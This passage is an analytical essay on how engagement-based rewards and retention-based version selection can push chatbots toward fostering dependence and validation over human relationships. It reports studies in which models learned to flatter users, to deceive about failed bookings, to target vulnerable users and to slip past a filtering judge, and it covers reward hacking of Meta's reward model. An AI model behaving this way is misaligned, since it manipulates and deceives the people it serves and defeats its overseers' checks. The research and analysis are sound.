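Tom could be an example of this if he comes to endorse avoiding his brother. A developer that added up his ratings would then conclude that he was satisfied. Scoring every reply by Tom's original preferences would not necessarily help. Carroll and colleagues point out that a therapy chatbot trained on what a user wanted at the start could keep encouraging unhealthy patterns of thought that he would otherwise have come to question. An assistant trained this way could also keep a user wary of other people if he was wary when he began using it.

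### Why no intention is needed

This argument doesn't require the assistant to plan to isolate anyone, or anyone at the company to want the woman to lose her friends. In some of its replies during training, the assistant will by chance agree a little more readily that the sister was selfish. If the users who get those replies return more often, and the reward counts return visits, training will make such replies more common. This can happen even if the model doesn't represent the woman's friendships at all.

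*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan et al., 2023) separates incentive from intent. A system has an incentive for a behavior if the behavior raises its reward in training. It has intent, in the paper's sense, if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how the behavior serves an objective. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) draws a similar distinction. Intention concerns an agent's reasons for choosing its policy, while a control incentive concerns whether the best policies would gain from controlling something.

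In their paper on socioaffective alignment, Kirk and colleagues use "social reward hacking" to describe how an AI's social cues can shape a user's preferences and perceptions in ways that raise the AI's reward at the expense of the user's long-term well-being. They think this may be most worrying when neither the system nor the user intends it. People can learn to recognize someone who is trying to manipulate them, but in that case no one is trying to.

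An incentive can also exist without having any effect. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, say an incentive for a behavior is present if the behavior would improve performance, and hidden if the learning method would not find the behavior even with plenty of capacity and training. A system may still not pursue an incentive that isn't hidden, because the data are poor, the task is too hard or other incentives are stronger. So the return-visit model gives a reason to expect fewer referrals, but only observing trained models can show whether they make fewer.

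### Does good advice bring people back?

The case in which a referral raises p to 0.92 is a serious objection because companies often treat return visits as a sign that they have served people well. *Introduction and Motivation*, a chapter on online experiments, describes how Microsoft weighs Bing's revenue against measures of user experience, including sessions per user. *Reinforcement Learning to Optimize Long-term User Engagement in Recommender Systems* (2019) proposes rewarding a recommender for quick return visits on the grounds that satisfied people use a system more.

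A longer horizon can also remove a bad incentive. In another example from their work on changing preferences, Carroll and colleagues describe a recommender that can show clickbait, which gets more engagement immediately but teaches people to distrust its recommendations. A system that looks one step ahead always chooses clickbait, while one that looks further ahead does not. The researchers note that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

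But this works only because clickbait eventually reduces engagement with the recommender. Emotional dependence could harm a person while increasing engagement, in which case looking further ahead makes the problem worse. Measures of use can rise when a service gets worse. Kohavi (2012) describes a bug that made Bing show very poor results and raised the number of distinct queries per user by over 10%, presumably because people had to keep searching. Sessions per user is a better measure than queries because it rises only when people choose to come back more often. Even so, *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) argues that people can have conflicting preferences, so what they use may not be what they want. The same paper also warns against assuming that everything with impulsive appeal is addictive or bad for its users.

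A referral probably builds some users' trust in the assistant and ends others' need for it. Suppose a referral would raise the chance of returning from 0.9 to 0.92 for half of users and lower it to 0.8 for the other half. The average V is about 6.90 if the assistant refers no one, 6.05 if it refers everyone, and 7.42 if it refers only the first half. A model that could tell the two groups apart would therefore get the most reward by referring only the people who would come back anyway. It could make many referrals and still fail the people whom a referral would help most. Models may be able to learn this kind of sorting. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) found that models trained on simulated approval learned to single out vulnerable users even when only 2% of users were vulnerable.

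### Users who recover but keep the assistant

Someone who no longer needs comfort may still need help with spreadsheets. Suppose that after any session, practical tasks bring the woman back with probability 0.8 and distress independently brings her back with probability 0.5. She stays away only if neither does, which happens 10% of the time, so p is 0.9. If her sister's help ends the distress, p falls to 0.8, and V is the same 4.17 as before. The objection is right that the developer keeps most of her value. The more varied her practical uses are, the less p falls. But the reward is still higher if she keeps both reasons to return.

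The incentive should be stronger for a companion app. If the user started from the same p of 0.9 but had only a 0.2 chance of returning for reasons other than distress, her recovery would cut V from 6.90 to about 1.23. That loss of 5.66 is about twice the general assistant's.

The formula also counts sessions instead of days. If the woman goes from writing every night to writing only on Sundays, V stays the same as long as she is just as likely to return eventually. A reward for returning quickly, like Kuaishou's, would fall even though she still uses the assistant.

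### Short training horizons

Developers mostly do not train chatbots on months of use. Williams and colleagues wrote in 2024 that current reinforcement learning methods maximize only short-term outcomes. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), Meta's published account of its social chatbots, fits this. The main reward was based on the preferences of trained annotators. Meta also tried models that predicted what users would do after a reply, and used two of them to select training examples. One predicted whether the user would give a thumbs-up, and the other whether the user would continue the conversation within ten minutes. *CharacterFlywheel* describes how to use such signals effectively in reinforcement learning as an open research question.

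This is good evidence that the full return-visit model does not describe how Meta trained these chatbots, but it is weaker evidence that the training did not discourage referral. A woman who puts down her phone to call her sister will probably not write back within ten minutes, so a selection rule that favors continued conversation would count against the reply that led her to call. Meta also compared successive versions over seven days of use, and selecting versions this way can partly replace a long training horizon.

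Krueger and colleagues tested whether setting γ to 0 is enough to make a learner ignore the future. Their learner played a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating lost it half a point immediately and gained it a full point in the next round, so a learner trained only on the present round should always refuse to cooperate. With ordinary training, it nearly always refused. The researchers then trained many learners side by side, regularly replacing the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best. In large groups, the learners often came to cooperate, although each was still training with γ = 0. Learners trained with Q-learning, another common method, cooperated 80% to 90% of the time in three runs out of five even without this selection, because their present and previous moves tended to match.

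A related effect appeared in a toy news recommender, where the articles shown to users affected their interests and their loyalty to the service. Adding the selection step made both the users' interests and the mix of users change faster. These systems are much simpler than a language model that talks to millions of people, but they show that a developer can't rule out long-horizon behavior just because the training code uses a short horizon.

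### Whether harmed users leave

If dependence makes people miserable, they might stop using the assistant, and the reward would then discourage whatever made them dependent. *Algorithmic Content Selection and the Impact of User Disengagement* (2024) models a platform where past satisfaction determines how likely people are to stay, and where those who leave are harder to win back. An assistant that upset its users would lose a great deal of future reward on such a platform. The paper also notes that a service has more trouble winning back users who switch to a much more addictive competitor, so losing users can hurt the more careful company too.

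*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes users who noticed the flattery, felt manipulated, and stopped talking to the chatbot except for practical tasks. This supports the objection only weakly, because a developer that counted return visits would still count the visits these users made for practical tasks. Putting them off would therefore reduce the reward for flattery only slightly.

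Other people stay in harmful conversations. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that after a message expressing romantic interest, from either the user or the chatbot, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. After the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient, the rest was more than 50% longer. These are correlations, and people who were already absorbed may have been more likely to prompt such messages. Still, if harmful conversations reliably drove people away, we would expect conversations to end sooner after these messages.

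Vecchione and colleagues found that some participants kept using chatbots despite worrying about dependency and one-sided validation, because other support was too expensive, too hard to get or too embarrassing to ask for. Their continued use was therefore a poor sign of satisfaction. Leaving is easier for someone who has another person to talk to, so an assistant that weakened its user's friendships would also make that user less likely to leave.

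## What training and selection on user responses have produced

In 2023, Chai Research set out openly to build chatbots that people would come back to. Its app offers AI characters that act as friends, mentors or fictional figures. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert et al., 2023) describes a system that looks crude next to current ones, but it reports the system's effect on both conversation length and retention.

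Paying people to judge which replies were engaging would have been slow and expensive for the company, so Irvine and colleagues used pseudo-labels, which they inferred from what users did next. A reply counted as engaging if the user kept writing, and as not engaging if the user pressed a button to get a different one. They trained a small reward model on millions of these examples and used it to select replies, without changing the chatbot itself. The chatbot, a model with 6 billion parameters that they had trained further on novels, drafted four replies to each message, and the app sent the one that scored highest.

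They then split new users into groups of at least 10,000, gave each group a different reward model or none, and followed them for 30 days. The gains below are relative to the group with no reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retention at day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps writing | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
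| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The reported gains of up to 70% in conversation length and more than 30% in retention come from different tests. The version that raised retention by 30.3% lengthened conversations by only 16.8%, and the version that lengthened them most in the same test raised retention the least. Users apparently came back more for replies they were content with than for replies chosen to keep them talking, which gives some support to the objection that return visits measure good service. Still, a simple filter raised retention by nearly a third, and nobody measured its effect on users' loneliness or friendships.

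### Hearts and annotators at Meta

Meta included users' reactions in the training reward. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict when a user of the Meta AI chatbot would put a heart on a reply, which users did for about one reply in a thousand. They chose hearts partly because they correlated with retention. New users whose share of hearts on the first day was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. The researchers then trained three versions of a model that differed only in the weight given to the heart score relative to separate scores for helpfulness and safety, and tested them on real users.

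The version with the heaviest weight on hearts got 28% more of them, and its average helpfulness score fell by 16%. Its tone became more cheerful. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, the uses where dependence is most likely.

But this version also learned to end conversations. The share of its replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and it asked about half as many follow-up questions, because users tend to leave a heart when signing off. In one example, a user said the day was going badly, and the reply that the reward model scored higher included a list of places to find support. The reward was chosen partly for its link to retention, yet here it favored something close to a referral. A user who leaves happy has already given the heart, so this result is expected if only the current reply counts.

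For Meta's social chatbots, Nie and colleagues gave annotators' preferences more weight than signals from users, which were noisy and easy to exploit. Users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery and "have a good night" are common, but not when the chatbot asked a useful clarifying question. Because Meta asked annotators to rank replies by how engaging they were, their preferences were still an estimate of engagement, though a less noisy one, and gave no separate weight to whether the conversation did the user any good.

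Meta ran week-long tests of its chatbot on random groups of users, measuring engagement breadth (how regularly users engaged at all) and engagement depth (how much they used the chatbot if they used it). Seven of the eight versions tested after the public launch in July 2024 raised both, by up to 8.8% for breadth and 19.4% for depth. The exception, version 12, lowered depth by 2.9%, even though the reward model preferred its replies to the previous version's 70.7% of the time on conversations from real users. Version 12 had learned to score well with the reward model, apparently in part by using many more emojis. Meta has since treated a preference rate above 65% as a warning.

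Across all 15 versions, the share of replies with positive sentiment rose from about 45% to 60%, and the share with a preachy tone fell from about 25% to under 18%. Users probably welcomed both changes. But an unrequested suggestion to see a therapist could easily count as preachy, and neither measure would show whether such suggestions had become rarer.

Neither system rewarded return visits directly. Han and colleagues found long-term signals such as retention much harder to predict from a reply, but they list retention among the signals to try next. Work on long-term rewards is more advanced in recommender systems. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes rewards that Pinterest now uses to raise long-term engagement and retention, and names return visits as a next step.

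### Training on users who reward the wrong thing

Meta's experiments show average effects over very large groups, which could hide harm to a small number of vulnerable people. Williams and colleagues built a simulation in 2024 to test this. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated the replies. The researchers counted conversations with especially good ratings as thumbs-up and those with especially bad ratings as thumbs-down. They trained the model on both, then ran another round of conversations between the new model and the simulated users.

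They tried four settings, at first with every user giving feedback that the model could game, meaning that harmful replies could win approval.

| Setting | The simulated user's situation | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Strongly wants to do something harmful, such as take drugs | Encourage it |
| Booking help | Wants a ticket, but the booking tool fails out of sight | Claim success, or cast doubt on the trip |
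| Advice on an action | Is unsure whether to try something harmful for the first time | Leave out the bad consequences |
| Political questions | Reveals an opinion in the question | Agree, however extreme the opinion |

The model learned these behaviors within a few rounds. Beforehand, it had mostly behaved well, although it already tended to agree with users about politics. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became much more harmful.

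In reality, not everyone in a therapy-like conversation would reward encouragement to take drugs, so Williams and colleagues next made only a minority of users gameable in this way. Each user came with a short profile, which implied that the gameable users were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot and described the others as independent. When only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behavior in those users and to give everyone else appropriate advice. This policy maximizes the reward because the two groups approve of different things. The model also targeted gameable users when the profiles did not describe anyone as gullible, so it could use other cues. An assistant with months of memory would have many more cues than a short profile provides.

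The obvious remedies, such as mixing ordinary safety data into every round of training, worked badly. Even when safety data made up 75% of the training data, it barely reduced the harmful behavior, though it improved the model's scores on standard safety tests. Those tests were already poor at detecting the problem. The model that targeted 2% of users scored about the same on sycophancy and toxicity as the model before training.

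The other remedy was to have a second model, GPT-4o-mini, judge the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. Williams and colleagues tried several versions, including a written set of principles and a five-point scale of harm. Filtering often helped, but no version worked best in every setting. In the therapy setting, the judge removed most of the plainly harmful conversations, but the model being trained still learned harmful behavior from borderline ones that got through. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but it learned instead to talk users out of the trip, which would be harder for a judge to detect.

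The users, their profiles and their ratings were all simulated. The harm was mostly bad encouragement or deception, and no simulated user lost a friend as a result. Conversations lasted only one or two exchanges. When Williams and colleagues tried as many as ten steps, training became unstable and harmful behavior did not increase much further. The experiment supports one part of the argument about dependence, that training can lead a model to single out the people whose approval is easiest to win, but it does not test a reward spread over months.

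Real users' ratings show a milder version of the same problem. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analyzed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the assistant might distort users' beliefs, replace their value judgments or lead them to act against their own values. In one pattern, people sent romantic messages exactly as Claude had written them, then came straight back for the next one. Severe cases of each type occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe signs got a thumbs-up more often than average. A model trained to judge replies by helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness also sometimes preferred the more disempowering reply. These are correlations, and some users may have wanted to be told what to do, but the findings suggest that a developer who trained on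 thumbs-up would get some pressure in this direction from real users as well as simulated ones.

Developers should still take account of what users tell them. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) found that models fixed the problem a user had raised much more often when they could see the user's feedback. AI judges often preferred the worse answer to the corrected one. A developer that replaced users' ratings with an AI judge's would lose some of this information.

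### How choosing between versions can favor dependence

Choosing versions by retention could quickly favor dependence, even with no user feedback in training. As a rough calculation, suppose a company builds two versions for each release that happen to differ in how strongly they lead people to rely on them, and keeps the one with better retention. Suppose the correlation between this trait and measured retention is 0.3, with accuracy, speed and luck accounting for the rest. If retention follows a bell curve, the better of two versions is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, so each choice shifts the trait by about 0.17 standard deviations (0.3 × 0.56). After twelve releases the shift is about two standard deviations, which would put a typical new version above roughly 98% of the versions the company could have started with.

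The 0.3 is invented, and the calculation assumes that each new pair varies around the last winner as much as the first pair did and that nothing counteracts the increase. If fostering reliance annoyed people, the correlation would be negative and selection would reduce the behaviour. Choosing between two finished models also provides far less information than training on millions of rated replies. It could plausibly make an assistant warmer, but it would be very slow to produce a behaviour as specific as talking a woman out of ringing her sister.

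Meta also chose its training method this way. Nie and colleagues rewarded only the last reply in a fixed stretch of conversation, but they compared two learning algorithms on a week of user engagement and adopted the one that raised engagement breadth by 1.52%. Users might take months to become dependent, so a week-long test would mostly detect early appeal. It would favor dependence only if the same traits produced both.

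### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and three days later it began withdrawing the update. The model had become so agreeable that when a user jokingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", it replied that the idea had potential. It also validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

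OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the GPT-4o update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company first said, in a statement quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". If that was the cause, the episode is poor evidence about what a long-horizon reward would do.

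The update is better evidence about selection. Before the release, some expert testers told OpenAI that the model felt slightly off. But the company's release checks included no test for sycophancy, and the users who tried the update liked it, so OpenAI went ahead. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reports that OpenAI had built many candidate versions and tried the best few on users. One stood out, according to four employees, partly because users were more likely to come back to it daily. OpenAI released that version even though the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought it was too eager to keep the conversation going.

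This is close to the selection described above, although users' stated preferences counted too, and it isn't clear how much the return visits contributed to the decision. The correction was incomplete, because OpenAI went back to a March version that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had by then also called too sycophantic.

OpenAI acted quickly because the flattery was absurd and users complained about it publicly. An update that made people feel deeply understood, without obvious flattery, might have scored just as well on return visits and drawn no complaints. OpenAI has since promised to block releases over behavioral problems even when tests on users look good, but this helps only with problems its staff or its tests can detect.

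### Warmer models from 2023 to 2025

Kirk and colleagues looked for a trend beyond the GPT-4o update by giving the same 100 prompts to 100 models released between 2023 and 2025. They had GPT-4.1 score the replies from 1 to 10 for relationship-seeking, meaning behavior that builds a personal bond, such as warmth, self-disclosure and signs of investment in the user. The average score rose by 0.95 points a year (95% confidence interval 0.69 to 1.21).

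The researchers compared the commercial models with a version of Llama whose relationship-seeking they could adjust from −1 (very cold) to +1 (very warm). The median model from 2025 matched a setting of about 0.28. People who talked to the adjustable model found it most engaging at about 0.5 and liked it less when it was warmer. Commercial models have therefore been moving toward the level users find most appealing, as one would expect if developers had trained or selected them on users' responses.

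Other causes could produce the same trend. Developers may have deliberately written warmer personalities because they thought people would find them kinder or easier to use. More capable models may also be better at imitating the friendly people in their training data. The scores come from a single AI judge, which may confuse fluent writing with warmth. The mix of companies in the sample could also have changed from year to year. Kirk and colleagues say only that training on short-term preferences may explain why current models are social and sycophantic.

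Finding the cause would require comparing models that differ in little besides their reward. The test with hearts at Meta was one such comparison, and giving more weight to users' approval made the tone more positive. The result shows that rewarding approval can have this effect, but not how much of the trend across 100 models it explains. Even if it explains most of the trend, a warmer tone need not displace human relationships, since a warm assistant can still tell a user to call her sister.

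### Subscriptions, running costs and lawsuits

Companies also have financial reasons not to want heavy users. Each reply costs money to produce, and a flat subscription brings in the same amount however many messages the user sends. Suppose a subscription costs $20 a month. An ordinary user sends 300 messages a month and stays for 10 months on average, while a dependent user sends 1,500 and stays for 20. If each reply costs the company one cent, it earns a total of $170 from the ordinary user and $100 from the dependent one. If each reply costs a tenth of a cent, it earns $197 from the ordinary user and $370 from the dependent one. In this example, the dependent user is more profitable when a reply costs less than about 0.7 cents.

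These numbers are made up, but they show that a flat fee discourages long conversations much more reliably than it discourages dependence. In practice, Irvine and colleagues found that having Chai's chatbot draft eight replies instead of four made conversations longer, but they kept to four because more drafts cost more and slowed the app down. Usage-based pricing removes this restraint because each extra message brings in revenue. *Position* (2026) lists such pricing, along with retention goals, among the pressures that favor keeping users satisfied in the moment over their longer-term well-being.

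Growth can also matter more to a company than the cost of serving each user. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told employees that GPT-5, the safer and less validating successor to GPT-4o, wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included raising the number of daily users by 5% by the end of the year. A company can meet such a goal with people who send one message a day, so it has a reason to encourage daily use even when long conversations lose money.

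Lawsuits push companies the other way. By November 2025, OpenAI faced five wrongful-death suits and had begun encouraging users to take breaks during long sessions, searching conversations for talk of suicide, and offering alerts to parents. The threat of liability probably gives companies a strong reason to prevent deaths and other disasters that are documented in transcripts, for example by referring suicidal users to a crisis line. It gives them much less reason to worry about a lonely user who has gradually stopped calling his brother and has nothing obvious to sue over, because suggesting that he phone a friend gives the company little legal protection.

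OpenAI has also been willing to lose some devoted users. Fortune (2026) reported that the company would retire GPT-4o on February 13, 2026, despite protests from people who preferred its personality. By then only 0.1% of ChatGPT's users, perhaps 100,000 people, still used it every day. Because so few users were at stake, the decision is weak evidence of what OpenAI would do if a large share of its users were that attached.

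## How constant validation competes with human confidants

Validation means affirming a user's feelings, views or conduct. A chatbot that gives it whatever the user writes could take over a friend's role without discouraging the friendship. Suppose the woman who quarreled with her sister tells the assistant about it at eleven at night. It replies within seconds that anyone would be hurt. She risks nothing by telling it, because it won't think less of her or repeat the story to her sister. She had expected little, so she now thinks better of it as a source of support. When her father falls the following week, she opens the app before she thinks of calling anyone.

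When a user wants to talk at eleven at night about a dispute with her sister, her closest friend may be asleep or busy with a child. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*, the psychologist Desmond Ong describes AI as "always available", "never tired" and "always patient", which no friend can be. The friend has also met the sister and may think the sister has a point, and she will want to talk about her own divorce too. Stanford computer scientist Myra Cheng thinks such friction can be productive and worries that AI makes it very easy to avoid (Stanford University, 2026).

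Because of these drawbacks, the woman can come to prefer the assistant even if her friend gives better support. Suppose the friend's support is worth 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the trouble of reaching her, the risk of an argument and the favor owed in return reduce that to 0.7. The assistant's support is worth 0.8 with no deduction, but the woman initially guesses 0.4. If each conversation moves her guess a fifth of the way toward what she actually got, the assistant overtakes the friend after seven conversations. If the friend has one distracted evening worth only 0.2 after the deduction, the same rule lowers the woman's estimate of her to 0.6, and the assistant needs only four. From then on the woman calls her friend less, so the friend has fewer chances to correct the bad impression.

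Those first conversations can happen by accident, before the woman prefers the assistant. But the assistant's support has to be nearly as good as the friend's. If its support were worth 0.65 and the friend's 0.7, the assistant would never overtake the friend, however often she used it.

Shi and colleagues call this process path dependence, meaning that earlier choices make similar later ones more likely. They think it is stronger with an AI than with a new human confidant, because the AI's support is consistent and people's is not. They also point out that friendships form and deepen when people share emotions and ask for support. Confiding in the assistant instead of a friend can therefore deprive the friendship of a chance to deepen, even if the assistant comforts her just as well.

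### How often models take the user's side

The best-known evidence that chatbots affirm too readily is *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, which Cheng, Lee and colleagues published in *Science* in March 2026. They measured how often 11 models, including GPT-4o, Claude, Gemini, Llama and DeepSeek, affirmed something the user had done or planned to do. On average, the models did so 49% more often than people did.

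The study used three sets of prompts. The first had 3,027 open requests for advice. The second had 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong, and it included only posts where the community had ruled against the writer. The third had 6,560 statements describing potentially harmful acts, such as faking a supervisor's signature. The models affirmed the user in 51% of the Reddit disputes and 47% of the statements about potentially harmful acts.

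The 51% sounds worse than it is, because the human figure for those posts is zero by construction. Any judge whose standards differed from the forum's would have affirmed some of the writers. For the other two sets, the rates include only replies that clearly took a side. For the typical model, that was 885 of the requests for advice and 1,432 of the harmful acts. The study also shows only that models are more affirming than strangers on the internet. It doesn't compare them with confidants, and the woman's best friend might take her side as quickly as any chatbot.

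Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants on how affirmation affects people. In two of them, participants imagined being in the wrong in one of four disputes from the Reddit forum and read a reply that either affirmed or criticized their actions. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict and discussed it with a model for eight rounds. The Decoder reproduces two of these conversations, both about leaving out a sibling. The affirming model praised how the user had communicated, while the other model called the exclusion unjustified and urged the user to consider the sibling's side.

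People who got affirmation felt more in the right, by 62% and 43% in the imagined disputes and 25% in the real ones. They were also less willing to apologize, try to improve the situation or change their own behavior, by 28% and 21% in the imagined disputes and 10% in the real ones. On a seven-point scale, the differences for the real disputes were about one point for feeling in the right and half a point for willingness to make amends. When participants wrote a message to the other person, 75% of those who had read criticism apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read affirmation.

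Participants also rated the affirming replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and trusted the model 6% to 9% more. In the live chats, they rated their likelihood of returning with similar questions 13% higher. The return-visit model depends on affirmation making users more likely to return, but these ratings measure intentions rather than actual return visits.

The main weakness of these experiments is that they compared affirmation with criticism rather than with a neutral reply, so some of the difference may have come from criticism making people more contrite. Cheng and colleagues explain that readers often took neutral replies as implicit approval. But *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared affirming and neutral models in a 1,099-person experiment on conflicts. After one conversation, people who had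 talked to the affirming model did not blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. The two studies measured different things, but criticism probably accounts for part of the effect in the *Science* experiments.

Users may not notice that a model is siding with them. Stanford University reports that participants couldn't tell when a model was being overly agreeable, perhaps because the models rarely said outright that the user was right. When one user had pretended to their girlfriend to be unemployed for two years, the model replied that this seemed to "stem from a genuine desire to understand the true dynamics" of the relationship. In the experiment that varied whether the reply supposedly came from a person or an AI, affirmation had a stronger effect on participants who saw the adviser as more objective.

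### Feeling heard by a machine

In *AI can help people feel heard* (2024), Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak tested whether a comforting reply helps less when the recipient knows that a machine wrote it. Messages written by an AI made people feel more heard than messages written by people, and independent raters found that the AI stuck to emotional support while people offered too many practical suggestions. But recipients felt less heard when they believed that an AI had written to them. With accurate labels, the two effects roughly canceled out, and people felt equally heard by either, according to the account of the experiment in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*.

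*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies with 6,282 participants. An AI wrote all the replies, and the researchers varied only whom they named as the writer. People found the same kind of reply more empathic and supportive when they thought a human had written it, but less so if they suspected that the human had used AI. The difference came mainly from replies that emphasized sharing the person's feelings and caring about them. This makes sense if people are comforted partly by the fact that somebody cares.

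People still lean toward humans when they can choose who responds to them. In four experiments, Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, found that participants who knew whether a human or an AI would answer chose the human 57% to 62% of the time. Yet participants rated the AI's replies as more empathic, felt more heard by them, and thought more effort had gone into them. The same pattern appeared in the last experiment, in which participants wrote about events in their own lives.

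This is only weak reassurance that people will keep confiding in friends. About a quarter of participants in two of the experiments chose the AI most of the time, and every participant could choose either kind of reply on equal terms, which the woman can't do at eleven at night. But the human replies came from strangers, such as research assistants and online participants, and a few sentences from someone who has known her for twenty years might easily beat both the strangers' replies and the AI's. Wenger and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

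The evidence so far suggests that an assistant's comfort does not fade with repeated use. In a three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, people felt slightly more understood by the assistant as the sessions went on, although it remembered nothing from one conversation to the next. The comfort could still fade if the replies become predictable. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* found that 83% to 90% of the AI replies in its main sample followed a single template, built from moves such as paraphrasing the person and validating their feelings, so after thirty evenings a user might well be able to predict the next reply.

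Telling people that a reply came from an AI does even less to protect their judgment. Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a human had written the reply and others that an AI had. Those who thought an AI had written it trusted it less, but affirmation changed their view of the dispute just as much.

### Where the next problem goes

The best direct evidence for path dependence comes from the 28-day trial that Shi and colleagues use, in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for about five minutes a day. Participants said at the start and the end whether they would rather discuss personal issues with a human or an AI.

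| Topic of the daily conversations | Preference for a human | Preference for an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | −10.3% | +11.6% |
| Open-ended | −5.4% | +9.5% |
| Non-personal | Little change | Little change |

The group with non-personal topics also used ChatGPT every day for a month, so familiarity with the product alone can't explain the difference. No one had instructed ChatGPT to act as an emotional supporter, either. But as Shi and colleagues acknowledge, these are stated preferences, not behavior, so the figures don't show whom participants turned to when something went wrong. Participants also preferred humans at the start, and a shift of this size may not have reversed that preference.

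The trial did not vary how validating ChatGPT was, either. People might have warmed to it because it was convenient, or because talking about a problem helps no matter who is listening. Ibrahim and colleagues did vary validation, randomly assigning 1,364 US adults to an affirming, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no AI. Those with an assistant had 12 conversations with it over three weeks. The researchers chose personal topics in which the user was doing or considering something unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. Unconditional validation should do the most damage in such cases, so the effects may be smaller in ordinary use.

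People were generally still more inclined to ask close friends and family for advice than to ask the assistant, but this gap was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale with the affirming version than with the neutral one. This effect is small. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one with the affirming assistant would have the smaller gap about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

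The affirming assistant also reduced friends' advantage in making people feel understood, although the friends had not become less understanding. People in the neutral group felt more understood by other people than by the assistant by 0.56 points, compared with only 0.13 in the affirming group. The affirming group was also slightly less satisfied with their social lives, at 5.51 against 5.70 out of 7. Ibrahim and colleagues' analysis links the lower satisfaction to this narrower gap, not to how good the assistant felt by itself.

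Over three weeks, participants with the affirming assistant spent as much time with other people as those with the neutral one. The trial did find a change in attitudes, which could lead to displacement later or could fade.

A single-conversation experiment in the same paper examines something closer to the woman's decision not to ring her friend. The researchers asked 592 people to describe a problem and name the person they would normally take it to. After discussing the problem with an affirming AI rather than a neutral one, people expected to need more effort to make that person understand, and felt more strongly that they had already talked it through enough. Both effects were small, though somewhat larger for friends and relatives than for partners. The researchers did not check whether people went on to talk to the person they had named.

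Another 500 participants had a short conversation with each of the three versions, without knowing which was which, and 54.6% chose to continue with the affirming one. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. If a developer let users pick their assistant's style, most would probably pick the affirming one.

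In the three-week trial, people with weaker social networks were not noticeably more affected than anyone else.

### Comforting someone without taking her side

An assistant can still be warm. It can validate the woman's feelings by telling her that she must be exhausted and that it makes sense to feel hurt. But if it adds that her sister is selfish, it endorses a judgment about someone it knows only from the other side of an argument, and if it says she was right to hang up, it endorses her conduct. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) lists building on one-sided stories about absent people as a distinct kind of sycophancy.

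Researchers have begun to write this distinction into their tests. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) instructs an AI judge that telling users their feelings are valid, or even calling them brave, does not by itself affirm what they did. Under these instructions, advice that treats the action as reasonable does affirm it, even without praise, and harsh words about the user's partner or parent do not count as challenging the user. *Position* argues that when raters reward affirmation, models learn to confuse support with endorsement because both sound kind.

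An assistant can soothe users without agreeing with them about who or what is to blame. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 answer 2,991 Reddit posts from people who were venting or asking for advice. It answered each post three times, once with no special instructions, once as a close friend and once as a licensed therapist. Two other models then scored the replies for soothing, for reframing (offering another way to see the situation) and for endorsing the user's account of who or what was to blame. A reply's soothing score barely predicted its endorsement score.

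| Change from the default reply, in standard deviations | As a friend | As a therapist |
|---|---|---|
| Soothing | +0.35 | +0.48 |
| Reframing | −0.08 | +0.22 |
| Endorsing | +0.21 | −0.10 |

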